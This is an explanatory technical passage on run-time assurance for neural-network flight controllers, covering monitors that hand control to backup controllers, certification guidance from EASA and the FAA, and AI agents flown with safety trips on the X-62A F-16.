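The aircraft can also be safe without a proof about the network if another controller takes over in time. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the aircraft during flight and hands control to a simple backup controller when a safety limit is near. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) explains how this works under ASTM F3269, an industry standard. Engineers treat the network's output as untrusted and certify the monitor separately as conventional software. The backup controller must also be trustworthy, though it may do less than the network.

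*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural network controllers. The real Auto GCAS already works this way, but with a human pilot instead of a neural network, and it uses no machine learning.

The monitor has to take over before the aircraft crosses the boundary beyond which the recovery fails. Heidlauf and colleagues suggest using this boundary as the trigger. To find out how close the aircraft is to it, the monitor can calculate how low the aircraft would go if the recovery started now. This is the same quantity as the robustness in the competition's F-16 test, so surrogates and maps made for falsification could help build the monitor.

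Simulating the full recovery each time may be too slow. With the fastest F-16 code, simulating a 15-second flight takes about 0.08 seconds, during which an aircraft in the competition's dive falls about 40 feet. A surrogate could respond sooner, but if it overestimates the clearance by 100 feet, it could delay the takeover until it is too late to recover. The monitor should therefore subtract an error margin from each prediction. Conformal inference can provide this margin, but covering 95 percent of flights is weak protection if the monitor is the last safeguard against a crash.

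The Guardrails filter uses a simplified model with eight variables instead. It predicts a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest safety margin m along the way. It then blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βm).

If m is in feet and β is 0.01, the backup command has less than 1 percent of the weight at a margin of 500 feet, 37 percent at 100 feet, and all of it at zero. The pilot therefore feels a gradual correction rather than a sudden takeover. The mathematical guarantee requires a backup manoeuvre that is safe in the model, which treats the aircraft as a point with zero angle of attack. A steep F-16 recovery depends heavily on angle of attack, so it would need a better model.

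The fallback controller doesn't always have to be correct in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), both the advanced controller and the fallback may contain errors. The fallback simulates its future commands until it has a sequence that keeps the system safe permanently, and safety depends on checking these sequences during flight. The paper applies this method to collision avoidance among several aircraft, using the full F-16 model. The method still relies on that model to predict the real flight.

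Engineers would need to run falsification on the network, monitor and fallback together, because the network might bring the aircraft to the takeover point while it is rolling fast or flying slowly, and the competition's search box includes neither condition. A second requirement should cover unnecessary takeovers, because a monitor that always intervenes would pass any test that only counts crashes. He and Schumann add that the switch mustn't make the commands jump suddenly or alternate rapidly between controllers.

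### What aviation rules require

Existing software standards such as DO-178C cover only conventional flight software, according to He and Schumann. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, report that by August 2026 the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, had published initial guidance on certifying machine learning. AS6983, a machine learning standard from a joint working group of the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, was still forthcoming.

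EASA's guidance extends the usual development process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests, with further stages for training and checking the network. Applicants have to:

- define the range of conditions in which the system will operate;
- give a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new data;
- test the network against its formal requirements;
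- show that its behaviour is stable throughout the operating range, including at the edges and in rare combinations of conditions.

Falsification is well suited to finding failures in those rare combinations, but it can't supply the numerical bound because its tests aren't a random sample. Christensen and colleagues also conclude from the guidance that statistical testing alone isn't enough, since no finite set of tests covers every possible input. If the evidence for the network is insufficient, EASA's objectives allow the applicant to add other protection, which He and Schumann provide through run-time assurance.

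The FAA tried a similar development process with Daedalean, a company that makes machine-learning systems for aircraft. In March 2021, FAA staff joined flight tests in Florida of a neural network that finds runways for landing. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) reports that the network did well in 18 approaches and that the process was compatible with the FAA's rules. This evidence is about a landing aid that leaves the pilot to fly the aircraft.

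So far, researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional development rules only up to assurance level C, and only for a few uses such as reading runway signs. Level A covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic, presumably including ground-collision recovery.

Christensen and colleagues propose a way to meet the strictest demands for collision avoidance. They use a neural network to compress the table of correct advice, check the network against every entry, and store corrections for its mistakes in a small extra table that the aircraft consults first. The best networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries, and the extra table corrected the rest. This method gives the correct advice at every grid point, but it requires a complete table of correct advice, which doesn't exist for an F-16 recovery. Agreement with a table also doesn't prove that following its advice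 keeps the aircraft safe.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

These rules are for civil aircraft, and the US Air Force has already flown neural controllers on an F-16 without waiting for them. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that four teams had flown different AI agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16, with a safety pilot aboard to take control if anything went wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that in autumn 2023 an AI agent on the X-62A flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, the first such fights outside a simulator.

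The protection didn't depend on the agents being correct. According to The Air Current, the aircraft has "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. Its designers proved the system in the late 1990s, and the Air Force left its core unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. The safety pilots could also disengage the AI independently, but never had to during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. Those flights are too small a sample to show that the agents rarely fail.

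An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said that the simulator differed from live flight and that, because of the safety trips, engineers could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. Each update may create new failures, so a team whose simulator is anywhere near as fast as the F-16 benchmark could search every new version for crashes before the next take-off.
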